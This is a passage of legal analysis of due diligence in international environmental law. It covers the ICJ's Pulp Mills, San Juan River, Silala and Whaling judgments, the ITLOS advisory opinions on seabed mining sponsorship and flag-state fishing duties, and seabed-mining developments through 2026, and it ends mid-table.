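Argentina also asked for the mill to be dismantled. The Court considered this disproportionate to a purely procedural breach and only declared that Uruguay had acted wrongfully. By then Orion had been running for nearly two and a half years. A government that expects this outcome has little to lose by building first, although it risks a court later finding real damage to the river.

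### The care that Uruguay owed

Later courts have mostly reused the general passages of the judgment. In paragraph 101 the ICJ traced the duty of prevention to the due diligence that a state owes in its own territory. A state must use "all the means at its disposal" to prevent activities in its territory, or in any area under its jurisdiction, from causing significant damage to another state's environment. In 2007 the court had referred to means "reasonably available". Taken literally, the 2010 wording is much harsher and would demand more than any government does in practice. The phrase is better read as limiting the duty to what the state is able to do, as similar words did for neutral states in the Hague rules of 1907.

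Argentina argued that the duties to prevent pollution and protect the river's ecological balance were obligations of result, so a change in the balance would itself prove a breach. In paragraph 187, on the ecological balance, the Court held that a duty to adopt and enforce regulatory measures is an obligation of conduct. Argentina therefore could not prove a breach merely by pointing to the algal bloom on the river in February 2009.

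Paragraph 197 deals with Article 41, the clause on pollution. A state must adopt appropriate rules, show "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", and supervise both public and private operators. A state would breach this duty if its ministry set a strict limit on chlorine compounds in a mill's waste water but never took a sample.

Article 41 also requires the parties to make rules that comply with applicable international agreements and are compatible, where relevant, with the guidelines of international technical bodies. Governments must take these guidelines into account, even though they are not binding by themselves, so a government's duty can change when a technical body revises its advice. Under the same article, the parties may not weaken the technical requirements already in their own law.

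### A requirement of general international law

The 1975 treaty does not mention environmental impact assessments, but both governments accepted that they had to carry one out and disagreed only about what it should cover. The Court gave its own reasons for the duty in paragraph 204.

The Court began with evolutive interpretation, citing its 2009 ruling on *comercio*, and applied it to the duty in the 1975 treaty to "protect and preserve" the river. It found that states had accepted impact assessment so widely that it "may now be considered a requirement under general international law" where a proposed industrial activity may have a significant adverse impact across a border, in particular on a shared resource. The Court added that a state planning works liable to affect the river would not have exercised due diligence if it did not assess their potential effects.

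These are separate arguments, and the last is the strongest. Lawyers normally prove a customary rule by surveying what states do, which the Court did not do. But the last argument holds even where the treaty has no suitable wording and there is little evidence of state practice, because a state can hardly take reasonable care over a danger it has not tried to measure.

The Court was much less demanding about what an assessment must contain. Argentina relied on the Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty on cross-border assessments, but neither country had joined it. It also relied on guidelines from the UN Environment Programme, which are not binding and set no minimum. In paragraph 205 the judges therefore left the specific content to each state's own law or to its decision on the particular project. They attached some conditions:

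- the content must suit the nature and size of the project and its likely harm
- the state must exercise due diligence in conducting the assessment
- the assessment must come before the project goes ahead
- once operations start, monitoring must follow, where necessary for the whole life of the project

By requiring monitoring, the Court came close to the continuing assessment that Weeramantry had called for in 1997.

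Argentina complained that Uruguay had not considered other sites for the Orion mill. The evidence showed that Botnia had evaluated four locations, and had rejected one because it had little fresh water and was an important bird habitat. Argentina also complained that nobody had properly consulted the people affected. The Court found no legal duty to consult them in the instruments Argentina cited, but found that Uruguay had consulted them.

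### Testing the mill against the figures

Argentina had to prove its substantive claims. It argued that a precautionary approach required Uruguay to show the mill was harmless. The ICJ accepted that such an approach might help in interpreting the treaty, but held that it did not reverse the burden of proof.

The judges held that diligence includes careful consideration of the technology a plant will use. They checked the Orion mill against a December 2001 EU reference document on best available techniques (BAT) for the pulp industry, which both governments treated as the industry standard. Orion used the kraft process, which according to the document accounted for about 80 per cent of world pulp production, and it bleached the pulp without elemental chlorine. The Court found no evidence that the mill failed to meet BAT in its discharges per tonne of pulp.

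The 80 per cent figure shows that the kraft process was common but not that it was best, so the comparison of discharges is stronger evidence. The document was also nearly six years old when the mill opened, but Argentina did not prove that a better technique had become available in the meantime. Without such proof, an old document is still reasonable evidence.

Some of the monitoring data appeared to support Argentina. On 9 January 2008, two months after the start-up, the waste water contained 13 milligrams per litre of chlorinated organic compounds, more than twice the limit of 6. The Court treated this as an isolated episode because nobody had shown a lasting problem. CARU also required at least 5.6 milligrams per litre of dissolved oxygen, which fish need, and Argentina alleged an average of 3.8. The Court was not persuaded that Argentina's figure measured dissolved oxygen, and other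 samples were well above the minimum.

Phosphorus, which feeds algae, was a harder issue because the river already exceeded Uruguay's own water-quality limit of 0.025 milligrams per litre before the mill opened. The Court found no breach, because the mill added an insignificant share and Uruguay was compensating by having the town's sewage treated. The offset is a fair reason, but the insignificance of the mill's share is a weaker one. If ten mills each add 1 per cent to an overloaded river, each share could be called insignificant, yet the load rises by a tenth. In the Bosnian Genocide case, the Court had refused to let states escape responsibility in a similar way by pointing to what others did.

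Two dissenting judges thought the Court was badly equipped to weigh the scientific evidence, partly because scientists had appeared as counsel, so the other side could not question them.

### The steps of 2015

The next two cases concerned the San Juan River, where Costa Rica had won in 2009 the right to carry tourists. Nicaragua, which owns the river, began dredging its lower part to improve navigation. Costa Rica, which owns the southern bank there, began building a road beside it in late 2010. Each state sued the other for failing to assess the harm. The ICJ joined the cases and decided both in *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015).

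The judges first removed a possible limit on the 2010 rule, which had referred to industrial activity. The duty to assess applies to any proposed activity that may have a significant adverse impact across a border. In paragraph 104 they set out how a diligent state proceeds:

1. Before starting, it finds out whether the activity carries a risk of significant transboundary harm. A preliminary assessment is one way to do this.
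2. If there is such a risk, it carries out a full EIA, with content that suits the circumstances.
3. If the EIA confirms the risk, it notifies the neighbour and consults it in good faith, where that is necessary to decide how to prevent or reduce the harm.

Tanaka, in *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua and Nicaragua v. Costa Rica*, stresses the close link between due diligence and the duties to assess, notify and consult. The International Court of Justice stated a wider rule on assessing risk in its 2025 climate opinion.

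At the first step, the Court found that Nicaragua's dredging posed no risk of significant harm, so Nicaragua did not have to carry out a full EIA or notify Costa Rica. A 2006 Nicaraguan study had dealt mainly with the country's own environment, but it had also concluded that the dredging would not significantly affect the Colorado River, the branch that carries about 90 per cent of the San Juan's water into Costa Rica. Experts for both sides later agreed. Nicaragua estimated that the dredging diverted less than 2 per cent of the Colorado's flow, and Costa Rica suggested no higher figure. Nicaragua lost on other points, including its activities on land that the Court found to be Costa Rican.

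Costa Rica's road was planned to run for 159.7 kilometres, 108.2 of them along the river and in places only a few metres from the bank. Earth from the slopes could easily wash into the water, and protected wetlands were nearby. Costa Rica said that it had made a preliminary assessment but produced no evidence of one. The Court held that, given the road's size and position, the risk was high enough to require a full EIA.

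Costa Rica replied that an emergency excused it from making an assessment, since it needed the road to reach and evacuate the border area during its confrontation with Nicaragua, and its own law allowed an exemption. The Court held that its 2010 judgment let domestic law determine what an assessment contains, but not whether a state must make one. It left open whether a true emergency could excuse or postpone the duty, because Costa Rica had not shown one. The road would take years to build and reached only part of the area, and the government declared the emergency in February 2011, after the work began.

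Costa Rica produced environmental studies from 2012 onwards, but they described damage the works had already done and proposed ways to limit it, so they could not replace an assessment made in time to change the design. The judges held unanimously that Costa Rica had breached its duty. As in 2010, the only remedy was a declaration.

The Court then rejected Nicaragua's claim that the road had caused significant harm, since the road contributed at most 2 per cent of the river's sediment. Costa Rica had therefore breached a duty that forms part of due diligence, but not its substantive duty to prevent harm. *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, an essay from the European Society of International Law, finds the Court ambiguous about how procedural and substantive duties relate. McIntyre, in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, had read the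 2010 judgment as making notification part of due diligence. On that reading, it is odd to call a state diligent in substance after it has skipped a step that diligence requires. The Court probably reached this result because the judges looked for actual harm when they considered the substantive duty, although an obligation of conduct should not depend on whether harm occurred.

### Small works on the Silala

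The Silala River rises in Bolivia and flows into Chile. Chile sued Bolivia at the ICJ in 2016, mainly to have the Court declare the river an international watercourse, which Bolivia had disputed. By the time the Court gave its judgment in *Dispute over the Status and Use of the Waters of the Silala* (2022), the two governments had come to agree on most points, and the Court found nothing left to decide on those points.

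The Court decided whether Bolivia should have notified Chile of several small projects near the springs, including a fish farm and some houses. Chile argued that states sharing a river must exchange information about any planned measure that might affect it. The Court held that customary law requires notification and consultation only where a planned activity poses a risk of significant harm. Chile had not shown or alleged such a risk, so the Court rejected this claim by fourteen votes to two.

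Under the threshold, governments don't have to report every small building project near a stream. But it also leaves the first judgement about risk to the state that wants to build, which usually has most of the information. A court can review that judgement later, but it can do little for the neighbouring state if the works are already finished.

### Can a state comply on paper?

The main criticism of these rulings is that a worthless document can satisfy a duty to assess if the duty has no minimum content. The owner of the pesticide plant on the border could commission a report on noise and dust that never mentions the poisonous gas. If national law requires nothing more, the government might claim to have done its duty.

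In a separate opinion in 2015, Judge Bhandari wanted the Court to draw minimum standards from the Espoo Convention. That treaty requires, among other things, a description of reasonable alternatives, an account of the methods used and a list of gaps in knowledge. These requirements would be useful, especially the last, but many states have never joined the convention, so it is hard to prove that its requirements reflect customary law.

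In her separate opinion, Donoghue (2015) started from a single customary duty to exercise due diligence in preventing significant transboundary harm. She agreed that Costa Rica should have assessed the road's impact, but doubted that state practice was uniform enough to support detailed rules on how to screen a project, what to include in an assessment or when to notify. She also thought that diligence might require notice at a different stage from the one the Court named. The Court's 2015 sequence leaves a gap because a neighbour often knows its own wells and fisheries best, but cannot help decide what the assessment should cover if it hears of the project only when the assessment is complete.

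Dugard (2015), in *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Dugard*, wanted the duty to assess to be separate from due diligence. If it is only a part of due diligence, he warned, a state can skip the assessment and argue years later that no harm occurred, so no diligence was due. He thought Nicaragua had done much the same with its dredging, for which he would have required an EIA for Costa Rica's wetlands. Donoghue's approach addresses this concern because, in her view, a state can breach its duty at the planning stage even if no damage follows. But the majority relied partly on what experts said after the dredging had begun, which gives Dugard's concern some support.

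He also denied that the lack of a detailed list leaves states free to write what they like. An assessment must by its nature cover some matters, and a study that ignores the size of the project or its likely harm does not count as one. This seems right, and it follows from paragraph 205, where the Court required diligence in the assessment itself. The report on noise and dust would fail because no careful official could accept it for a plant full of poisonous gas. A study that used toxicology thirty years out of date would fail for the same reason, even if it covered every heading in the national regulations. A fixed list alone would not ensure diligence, because a company can fill in each heading badly.

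The weakness of relying on diligence is that officials and companies learn what it requires only when a court rules on a particular study. Pulp Mills came closest to such a ruling, but Argentina's complaints about the assessment of the Orion mill failed on the evidence, so the judges did not have to decide how poor a study can be before it breaches the duty.

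## The seabed mining opinion of 2011

Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, had agreed to sponsor a company that hoped to mine the deep seabed. It feared being held liable for more than it could ever pay, and wanted to know in advance what diligence required of it. Its concern led to an advisory opinion in 2011, which contains the clearest statement by a court up to that time that the care a state owes can change as knowledge grows.

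### Why a mining company needs a state

Parts of the Pacific floor are covered with nodules, lumps of rock rich in manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls the seabed beyond national jurisdiction "the Area" and declares its minerals the common heritage of mankind. The International Seabed Authority, an organisation of the convention's member states, makes the rules for mining in the Area and grants the contracts.

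A private company can get a contract only if a member state sponsors it, and no state has to do so. The sponsor is the state whose nationality the company has. If another state or its nationals effectively control the company, it needs that state's sponsorship too. The convention binds states, not companies, so the drafters wanted a state to take responsibility for every private miner.

In April 2008 Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), sponsored by Nauru, and Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd (TOML), sponsored by Tonga, applied to explore for nodules in areas reserved for the Authority and developing countries. Nauru had assumed that it could limit its liability. In March 2010 it proposed that the Authority ask for legal advice. It explained that a country that mines on land generally risks only what it already has, while a sponsor might "face losing more than it actually has". The Authority's Council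 turned down Nauru's detailed list of questions but agreed to ask three general ones about what sponsors must do, when they are liable, and which measures are enough.

The questions went to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a court in Hamburg. The Chamber's eleven judges answered them unanimously in *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011).

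### "Responsibility to ensure"

Under Article 139 of the convention, states have the "responsibility to ensure" that mining in the Area follows the convention. The judges pointed out that "responsibility" here means an obligation, not the consequences of breaking one. In paragraphs 107 to 116 they described a duty with two steps, in which the convention binds the state and the state must then use its own legal system to bind and supervise the company. A government could be put under a similar duty to bind and supervise AI developers.

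Suppose the Authority limits how much sediment a mining machine may stir up. The sponsoring state must make that limit enforceable in its own law, with penalties, and check that the company keeps to it. If the company exceeds the limit anyway, the state has broken its own obligations only if its law or supervision was inadequate. The Chamber classed the state's duty as an obligation of conduct, relying on *Pulp Mills* and the International Law Commission's 2001 commentary.

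The judges noted that treaties often use "ensure" for obligations that neither make a state liable for every private violation nor let it avoid all responsibility for private conduct. The French and Spanish texts of Article 139 support this reading, since their verbs, *veiller à* and *velar*, mean to watch over something.

The opinion is less clear about how much effort the state owes. Paragraph 110 requires it "to do the utmost", while later paragraphs require measures that are "reasonably appropriate". Doing the utmost might mean putting an inspector on every mining ship, when relying on the ship's data and occasional visits might be reasonable. One way to reconcile the two is to read the opinion as letting the state choose any reasonable set of laws and checks but requiring it to apply them as well as it can.

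The state's freedom to choose has limits. Its environmental rules may be stricter than the Authority's but not weaker. The state also cannot rely on a private agreement with the company, because outsiders may be unable to read it and cannot enforce it. Its laws should remain in force for as long as the company's contract does.

### Can the standard relax as well as tighten?

In paragraph 117, the Chamber called due diligence "a variable concept" and said that measures once considered diligent enough may become inadequate in light of new scientific or technological knowledge. The judges cited no authority for this, although the 2001 commentary contains much the same idea.

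The standard also depends on the risk of the activity. Prospecting, the first search for deposits, is generally less risky than exploration, in which a company with exclusive rights studies a deposit and tests its equipment. Exploration is less risky than exploitation, the commercial recovery of minerals. A sponsor might therefore accept a yearly report while its company takes samples, but need independent monitoring once the company is mining nodules commercially. (Prospecting needs no sponsor, though the judges thought parts of their opinion might apply to it.) Different minerals may also call for different levels of care.

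Paragraph 117 describes the standard only as becoming stricter over time. But in its formal answer to the first question, the Chamber said that the standard depends on the level of risk and "may vary over time", without saying in which direction. If greater risk calls for greater care, a risk that turns out to be smaller should presumably call for less.

A sponsoring state might require a company to measure sediment at forty points, some 50 kilometres from the mine, because nobody knows how far the sediment drifts. If ten years of measurements then show that nearly all of it settles within 5 kilometres, a careful state could drop the most distant points, because measuring there no longer protects anything.

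In practice the standard will still tighten more easily than it relaxes. The Authority's rules are a minimum, so unless the Authority changes them, a sponsoring state can drop only the precautions it added itself. The Chamber also held that a state must keep its measures under review so that they meet "current standards", and those standards may have risen for other reasons, such as the invention of a cleaner machine. Finally, a state needs good evidence that a risk is small, and it can learn little about the effects of thirty years of mining from a two-week test that finds no dead animals.

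### Precaution as part of diligence

Sponsors also have what the Chamber called direct obligations, which they must meet themselves, whatever the company does. It named six as among the most important:

- helping the Authority to control mining
- applying a precautionary approach
- applying best environmental practices
- making sure that money or help is available if the Authority issues an emergency order
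- giving victims of pollution a way to claim compensation
- conducting environmental impact assessments

These duties are hard to distinguish from the duty to ensure, because most are worded as duties to ensure something, and meeting them counts as evidence of diligence. The difference matters mainly for liability.

The judges extended the customary duty to assess environmental impact, recognised in *Pulp Mills*, to places that belong to no state. They also noted that the Authority's regulations and recommendations specify what an assessment must cover, which the ICJ had left to each government. Under these rules, for example, monitoring compares a mined zone with an unmined one.

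The precautionary approach comes from Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which is not legally binding. It says that states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Authority's regulations made this a binding duty for sponsors. In paragraph 131, the Chamber held that precaution is also an integral part of due diligence, even where the regulations do not apply. The duty of care applies when scientific evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks", and a sponsor that disregards those risks is in breach.

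Under this test, an uncertain risk can require a state to act, although uncertainty did not help Hungary's plea of necessity in 1997. A report as inconclusive as the one from Hungary's Academy of Sciences would probably oblige a sponsoring state at least to commission further studies.

Paragraph 131 omits Principle 15's conditions that the threatened damage be serious or irreversible and that the measures be cost-effective. Read alone, it could require action on any plausible risk, however trivial. It makes more sense to read it with paragraph 117, so that the response is proportionate to the risk.

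The Chamber's main precedent was the *Southern Bluefin Tuna* cases of 1999, in which Australia and New Zealand objected to Japan's experimental fishing of a depleted stock. The Tribunal could not settle the scientific dispute, but it ordered urgent conservation measures and told all three states to act with "prudence and caution". In 2011 the Chamber called the link between diligence and precaution "implicit" in that order. The order is fairly weak support, since it was only temporary and arbitrators revoked it in 2000 because they had no jurisdiction. The better argument is that a state with a duty to monitor an activity cannot be diligent if it ignores every warning that has not been proved.

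The Chamber found a trend toward making precaution a rule of customary law, but did not hold that it already was one. It treated precaution as part of due diligence, so sponsoring states must take precautions even without a settled customary rule.

### How new rules for one mineral changed the rules for another

When NORI and TOML applied, the regulations on nodules dated from 2000, and the standard contract in those regulations required a company to use the "best technology" available to it. In 2010 the Authority adopted regulations for sulphides, metal-rich deposits that form around hot springs on the seabed, and these required "best environmental practices". A nodule company could satisfy the older wording by buying the most advanced machine on the market, but under the newer wording it must also run the machine well, for instance by planning its routes around sensitive habitats.

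In paragraphs 136 and 137, the judges applied the newer standard to sponsors of nodule mining as well. They inferred from the 2010 regulations that scientific progress had convinced the Authority's members of the need for sponsors to follow best environmental practices in general. They concluded that these practices had become part of the due diligence required of every sponsor, and that the older regulations should be read accordingly unless there was a specific reason not to.

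The inference about science is the weak point, because the judges did not identify any discovery made between 2000 and 2010. The members may have come to care more about the deep sea without learning anything new about it. Paragraph 117 also supports another explanation, that different minerals may require different levels of care. The hot springs where sulphides form support unusual animals, so governments might have wanted the stricter rule for sulphides alone.

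The objection from consent is weaker here than in the Danube case. The same organisation adopted both sets of regulations, and its members could have written an exception for nodules. In 2013 the Authority added best environmental practices to the nodule regulations, so the judges seem to have understood its members correctly.

### Rich and poor sponsors

The Chamber held in paragraph 158 that the general rules on duties and liability apply equally to all sponsoring states, because no provision makes an exception for developing ones. The convention does give developing states other advantages, such as reserved mining areas, training and access to technology.

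The judges also gave the practical reason that if poor states owed less care, companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries there to escape strict supervision. They feared the spread of sponsoring states "of convenience", similar to the countries with lenient rules where shipowners register their vessels.

The opinion still makes some allowance for capacity. Under Principle 15, states apply precaution "according to their capabilities", so this duty may be stricter for a rich sponsor. How strict it is depends on the state's scientific knowledge and technical capability in the relevant field. The duty to follow best environmental practices contains no such allowance. The allowance for precaution creates an inconsistency, because precaution is part of due diligence, which is supposed to be the same for every state. Perhaps a poor sponsor may do less research of its own but must have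 equally good laws and supervision.

The 2001 commentary on transboundary harm was more lenient towards poor states than the 2011 opinion. The difference is arguably justified because a government can decline to sponsor a mining company but cannot avoid having factories and rivers on its territory. It can also charge the company for supervision. Even so, a small government will struggle to check on a ship thousands of kilometres away, and much of what it knows will come from the company.

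The case of NORI, now a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, shows how hard it is to recognise a sponsor of convenience. The arrangement looks like the one the judges feared, but a foreign investor has a reason to work with Nauru even if Nauru's rules are strict, because the reserved areas are open only to the Authority and developing countries.

### Damage that nobody pays for

A sponsoring state owes compensation only if it failed to meet its own duties, damage occurred and its failure caused the damage. The claimant must prove the causal link. The Chamber rejected strict liability, which some participants had proposed, and held that the state does not have to cover whatever the company cannot pay.

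Suppose a company causes 500 million dollars of damage, pays 100 million and goes bankrupt. The result depends on what the sponsor did:

| The sponsor's conduct | What the sponsor owes |
|---|---|
| It had suitable laws and supervised the company properly | Nothing |
| It never inspected the ship, and an inspection would have prevented the damage | The remaining 400 million dollars |
| It never inspected the ship, but an inspection would not have found the fault | No compensation, although it broke its duty |

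The first and third cases leave 400 million dollars of damage uncovered. The judges acknowledged this gap and suggested that the Authority set up a trust fund.

A sponsor that breaks a direct obligation cannot defend itself by showing that it took all necessary and appropriate measures to make the company comply. A sponsor that neglects its duties commits a wrong under customary law even if it causes no damage. The Chamber was clearer on this point than the ICJ had been in the *Bosnian Genocide* case, because it required damage for compensation but not for the breach itself.

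Nauru therefore got a fairly reassuring answer. A state that passes proper laws and enforces them will not go bankrupt because of its contractor. But the marine environment, or whoever depends on it, bears any loss that the company cannot cover.

### From mining companies to fishing fleets

The Tribunal soon applied the same reasoning to fishing. The Sub-Regional Fisheries Commission, an organisation of seven West African countries, was struggling with illegal fishing by foreign vessels in waters where most stocks were already fished to the limit or beyond (Stephens, 2015, *ITLOS Advisory Opinion*). In 2013 the Commission asked the Tribunal what the flag state, the country where a vessel is registered, must do about such fishing.

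The Tribunal answered in April 2015 that flag states have a due diligence obligation to ensure that their vessels do not fish illegally in other countries' waters. This was the full Tribunal's first advisory opinion, and states had disagreed about whether it could give one (Becker, 2017, *Request for an Advisory Opinion Submitted by the Sub-regional Fisheries Commission (SRFC)*). Like a sponsoring state, a flag state lends its nationality to a private business and must then supervise it far from home.

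Mongabay's *Flag states can be held liable for violations of fishing vessels abroad* (2015) gives the example of a German-flagged boat that exceeds its permitted catch off the Gambia. The Gambia could bring a claim against the European Union, which manages fisheries for its members, if the EU could not show that it had taken measures to prevent the overfishing. The excess catch alone would not be enough for a claim. The 2015 opinion extended the duty of due diligence well beyond the special rules on seabed mining to fishing, an industry with many thousands of vessels.

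### Seabed mining up to 2026

NORI received its exploration contract in 2011, but its sponsor, Nauru, did not pass a law on seabed minerals until 2015. TOML received its contract in 2012, and its sponsor, Tonga, passed such a law in 2014. The Chamber had described these laws as necessary for a sponsor to meet its duty of diligence throughout a contract, so for some years both states would have had difficulty defending themselves if their companies had caused damage.

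The strictest level of care in paragraph 117, for exploitation, is untested because the Authority has approved no commercial mining. It has been drafting exploitation regulations since 2014. *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports that liability and environmental compensation were among the unresolved issues when the Authority's Council met in March 2026. The annual session ended in the summer without agreement, and blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026) cites the conservation group WWF's count of more than 45 countries that support a moratorium.

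Meanwhile, a route has opened that avoids sponsorship. The United States never joined the convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law. In January 2026 The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied to mine 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, partly in areas where NORI and TOML hold contracts. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that the company expects a decision by the end of March 2027.

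The Authority opened an inquiry into whether its contractors, NORI and TOML in particular, were breaking their contracts. Both companies sued it. In July 2026 the Seabed Disputes Chamber ordered the Authority to follow due process and give them the information they needed to respond, but declined to suspend the inquiry. These were the first contentious cases under the convention's mining rules, according to *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The Chamber has therefore never judged whether a particular sponsor was diligent. Later in July, the Authority extended NORI's contract, according to PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026).

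The 2011 opinion offers some guidance on what Nauru and Tonga should do in the meantime. A diligent sponsor would at least find out whether its contractor is helping the American subsidiary, and would act if that broke the contract. Canada's position is harder to determine. Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority* notes that Article 139 refers to companies with the nationality of a member state, and that The Metals Company is Canadian. But the Chamber read the article as addressed to sponsors, because it assumed no company could mine in the Area without a sponsor.

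The convention does not bind the United States, so the first step of the 2011 structure is missing. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that customary law still obliges the country to prevent pollution, exercise due diligence and require an impact assessment before mining begins. He would use the convention's stricter rule, that national laws be no less effective than the Authority's, as evidence of what due diligence requires in the Area. The argument is strong for prevention and impact assessment, which the ICJ has recognised as general law, but weaker for the Authority's detailed standards, since the United States can object that it never agreed to let the Authority set them.

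The Authority could ask the Chamber for a second advisory opinion on this question. Its Assembly was due to consider such a request in July 2026, according to *ISA moves to challenge US, curb mining race*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Assembly probably did not adopt the request, since WWF complained afterwards that its only significant decision, apart from the budget, was to give mining companies provisional observer status.

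## The whaling judgment of 2014 and how courts review science

The care a state owes depends on the science, so a court that reviews the state's effort has to deal with that science. The judges of the ICJ are lawyers, and they may well get scientific disputes wrong if they settle them themselves. But if they accept whatever a government's experts tell them, the duty means little. In its 2014 judgment on whaling in the Antarctic, the Court examined a Japanese research programme in great detail. It asked whether the programme made sense as a way of reaching Japan's stated aims, and did not rule on which scientists were right.

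### Scientists as counsel

In the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, scientists on Argentina's and Uruguay's legal teams addressed the Court as counsel. The other side cannot cross-examine counsel, and the judges cannot do so directly. As the ICJ (2018) later acknowledged, this leaves the truth of such experts' statements untested. The Court said in paragraph 167 of its judgment that it would have found the experts more useful as witnesses. It then weighed the evidence on its own and found that Argentina had not proved its claims about pollution.

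In *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma* (2010), the two judges considered this method so poor that they could not say whether Uruguay had broken its duty to protect the river. They argued that judges cannot work out on their own whether to model a river in two or three dimensions, or what chain of causes leads to an algal bloom. They accused the majority of using the burden of proof to settle questions it did not fully understand. In a separate opinion published with the judgment (ICJ, 2010), Judge Greenwood agreed with the majority that Argentina had not proved its case. Both views can be correct, since a claimant may fail to prove its case before a court that has done too little to establish the facts.

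The Court had two powers it did not use. Under Article 62 of its Rules, it could have asked the parties to produce experts for questioning. Under Article 50 of its Statute, it could have appointed its own experts, and the parties could then have commented on their report. In a declaration, Yusuf (2010) argued that this would have given the parties more confidence in how the Court evaluated their scientific information.

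### A treaty exception for research

The 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling set up a commission of member states that fixes catch limits. In 1982 the commission adopted a moratorium, which set the limits for commercial whaling at zero. Japan objected at first but withdrew its objection in 1986. As an exception, Article VIII of the convention allows a government to permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", with whatever limits on numbers it "thinks fit".

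Japan began a research programme called JARPA in the first season after the whaling moratorium took effect for Japan. Over eighteen years, its ships killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales. In 2005 Japan replaced JARPA with JARPA II, which had four aims: monitoring the Antarctic ecosystem, modelling competition among whale species, tracking changes in stock structure, and improving the management of minke whales. Japan planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year under JARPA II. JARPA's annual target in its last years had been about 400 minke whales and no fin whales or humpbacks.

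Australia sued in 2010, calling the programme commercial whaling under the guise of science, and New Zealand intervened. The issue was whether Japan's permits came within an exception, not whether Japan had exercised due diligence. But a court faces much the same problem when a state says that its inspections or safety tests were good enough, and the court can use the method of the 2014 judgment there too.

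### The test of reasonableness

In *Whaling in the Antarctic*, the ICJ first had to choose a standard of review, meaning how closely it would examine Japan's decision. Japan initially argued that the Court could intervene only if the decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or made in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings, Japan accepted that the decision must be objectively reasonable and rest on "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence", a formula from World Trade Organization (WTO) case law. The Court held that whether a state's whaling is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception".

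Under the test in paragraph 67, the Court first asks whether the programme involves scientific research. If it does, the Court asks whether the killing is "for purposes of" that research, which depends on whether the programme's design and implementation are reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. Because Japan had granted the permits, the Court expected Japan to explain the objective basis for them.

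Australia wanted the Court to define scientific research by four criteria: defined and achievable aims, appropriate methods, peer review, and no harm to whale stocks. The Court declined because the criteria largely reflected what one of Australia's experts regarded as well-conceived research, and it offered no definition of its own. In paragraph 127 it found that JARPA II could broadly count as scientific research, since its scientific staff systematically collected and analysed data. The result therefore depended on whether the programme's design was reasonable.

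Under paragraph 88, that inquiry covers the use and scale of lethal methods, how researchers chose sample sizes, the gap between planned and actual catches, the time frame, the published results, and cooperation with related projects. The Court does not judge the scientific merit of a programme's aims or ask whether its design is the best possible.

Money and motives played only a limited role in the judgment. The convention allows a government to sell the meat, and officials may have reasons other than research for supporting a programme. But a state may not fund the research by killing more whales than the research reasonably needs.

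### The experts under cross-examination

This time the scientists appeared as witnesses. The parties exchanged the experts' written statements in April 2013 and could answer them in writing by the end of May. At the hearings, opposing counsel cross-examined the experts, and several judges questioned them. Australia called Marc Mangel, a mathematical biologist, and Nick Gales, the chief scientist of its Antarctic programme. Japan called Lars Walløe, a Norwegian professor who advised his own government on marine mammals. None of the scientists who had designed JARPA II testified.

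Walløe supported much of Japan's case. He testified that the minke sample was of the right magnitude, although he did not give the Court his calculations. But he conceded that Japanese scientists had not always explained clearly how they set the sample sizes. He thought funding had influenced the numbers, though he did not object to this. He also called the fin whale proposal "not very well conceived". These concessions were valuable evidence because they came from Japan's own witness.

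The judges relied on points like these, where the experts agreed or one side did not answer the other's evidence. When the experts disagreed about the value of studying stomach contents, or about how reliably ear plugs show a whale's age, the judges treated the dispute as a matter of scientific opinion and did not resolve it.

### Testing the design against its aims

Both sides agreed that researchers cannot examine a whale's internal organs without killing it, so the Court did not find lethal methods unreasonable in themselves. But Japan had doubled its minke target, and a judge asked how it had studied non-lethal methods before setting the numbers. Japan produced two documents. One was a one-page summary of a disagreement among scientists in 1997. The other, from 2007, concerned the old programme and described lethal methods as more desirable because they could recover the cost of the research.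 The Court found no evidence that Japan had ever studied whether it could kill fewer whales and use more biopsies, satellite tags or sightings.

The sample sizes came from a standard equation that Australia accepted. They depend heavily on what the researchers want to detect and how long they are willing to wait. The figures below, from Japan's plan, show how many minke whales are needed each year to detect a fall in the pregnancy rate from a starting level of 90 per cent of mature females.

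| Rate of decline to detect | Whales a year, six-year study | Whales a year, twelve-year study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5 per cent | 663 | 87 |
| 2 per cent | 348 | 45 |

A slow decline is hard to distinguish from chance, so detecting it takes a larger sample or a longer study, which gives the decline time to build up. For this item the researchers chose the six-year period and recommended between 663 and 1,617 whales. The Court objected that Japan gave shifting explanations for the six-year period, which Walløe himself called arbitrary, but it did not say that the researchers should have chosen twelve years. Japan had also explained its choice of the rate of change for only one of the six items that determined the total. The choices nevertheless kept producing a figure of about 850, which supported Australia's suspicion that Japan had started with the total and worked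 backwards.

For fin and humpback whales, the researchers used a twelve-year study period. They calculated that they needed at least 131 whales of each species a year to detect a given change in the age of sexual maturity, but the plan set the target at 50. This also weakened the case for the minke target. Japan had justified the larger minke catch by the need to model competition among the three species, but the plan could not produce adequate data on two of them. The programme was due for review every six years, so the data on fin and humpback whales would be only half complete at the first review.

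The actual catches were very different from the plan:

| Species | Yearly target | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
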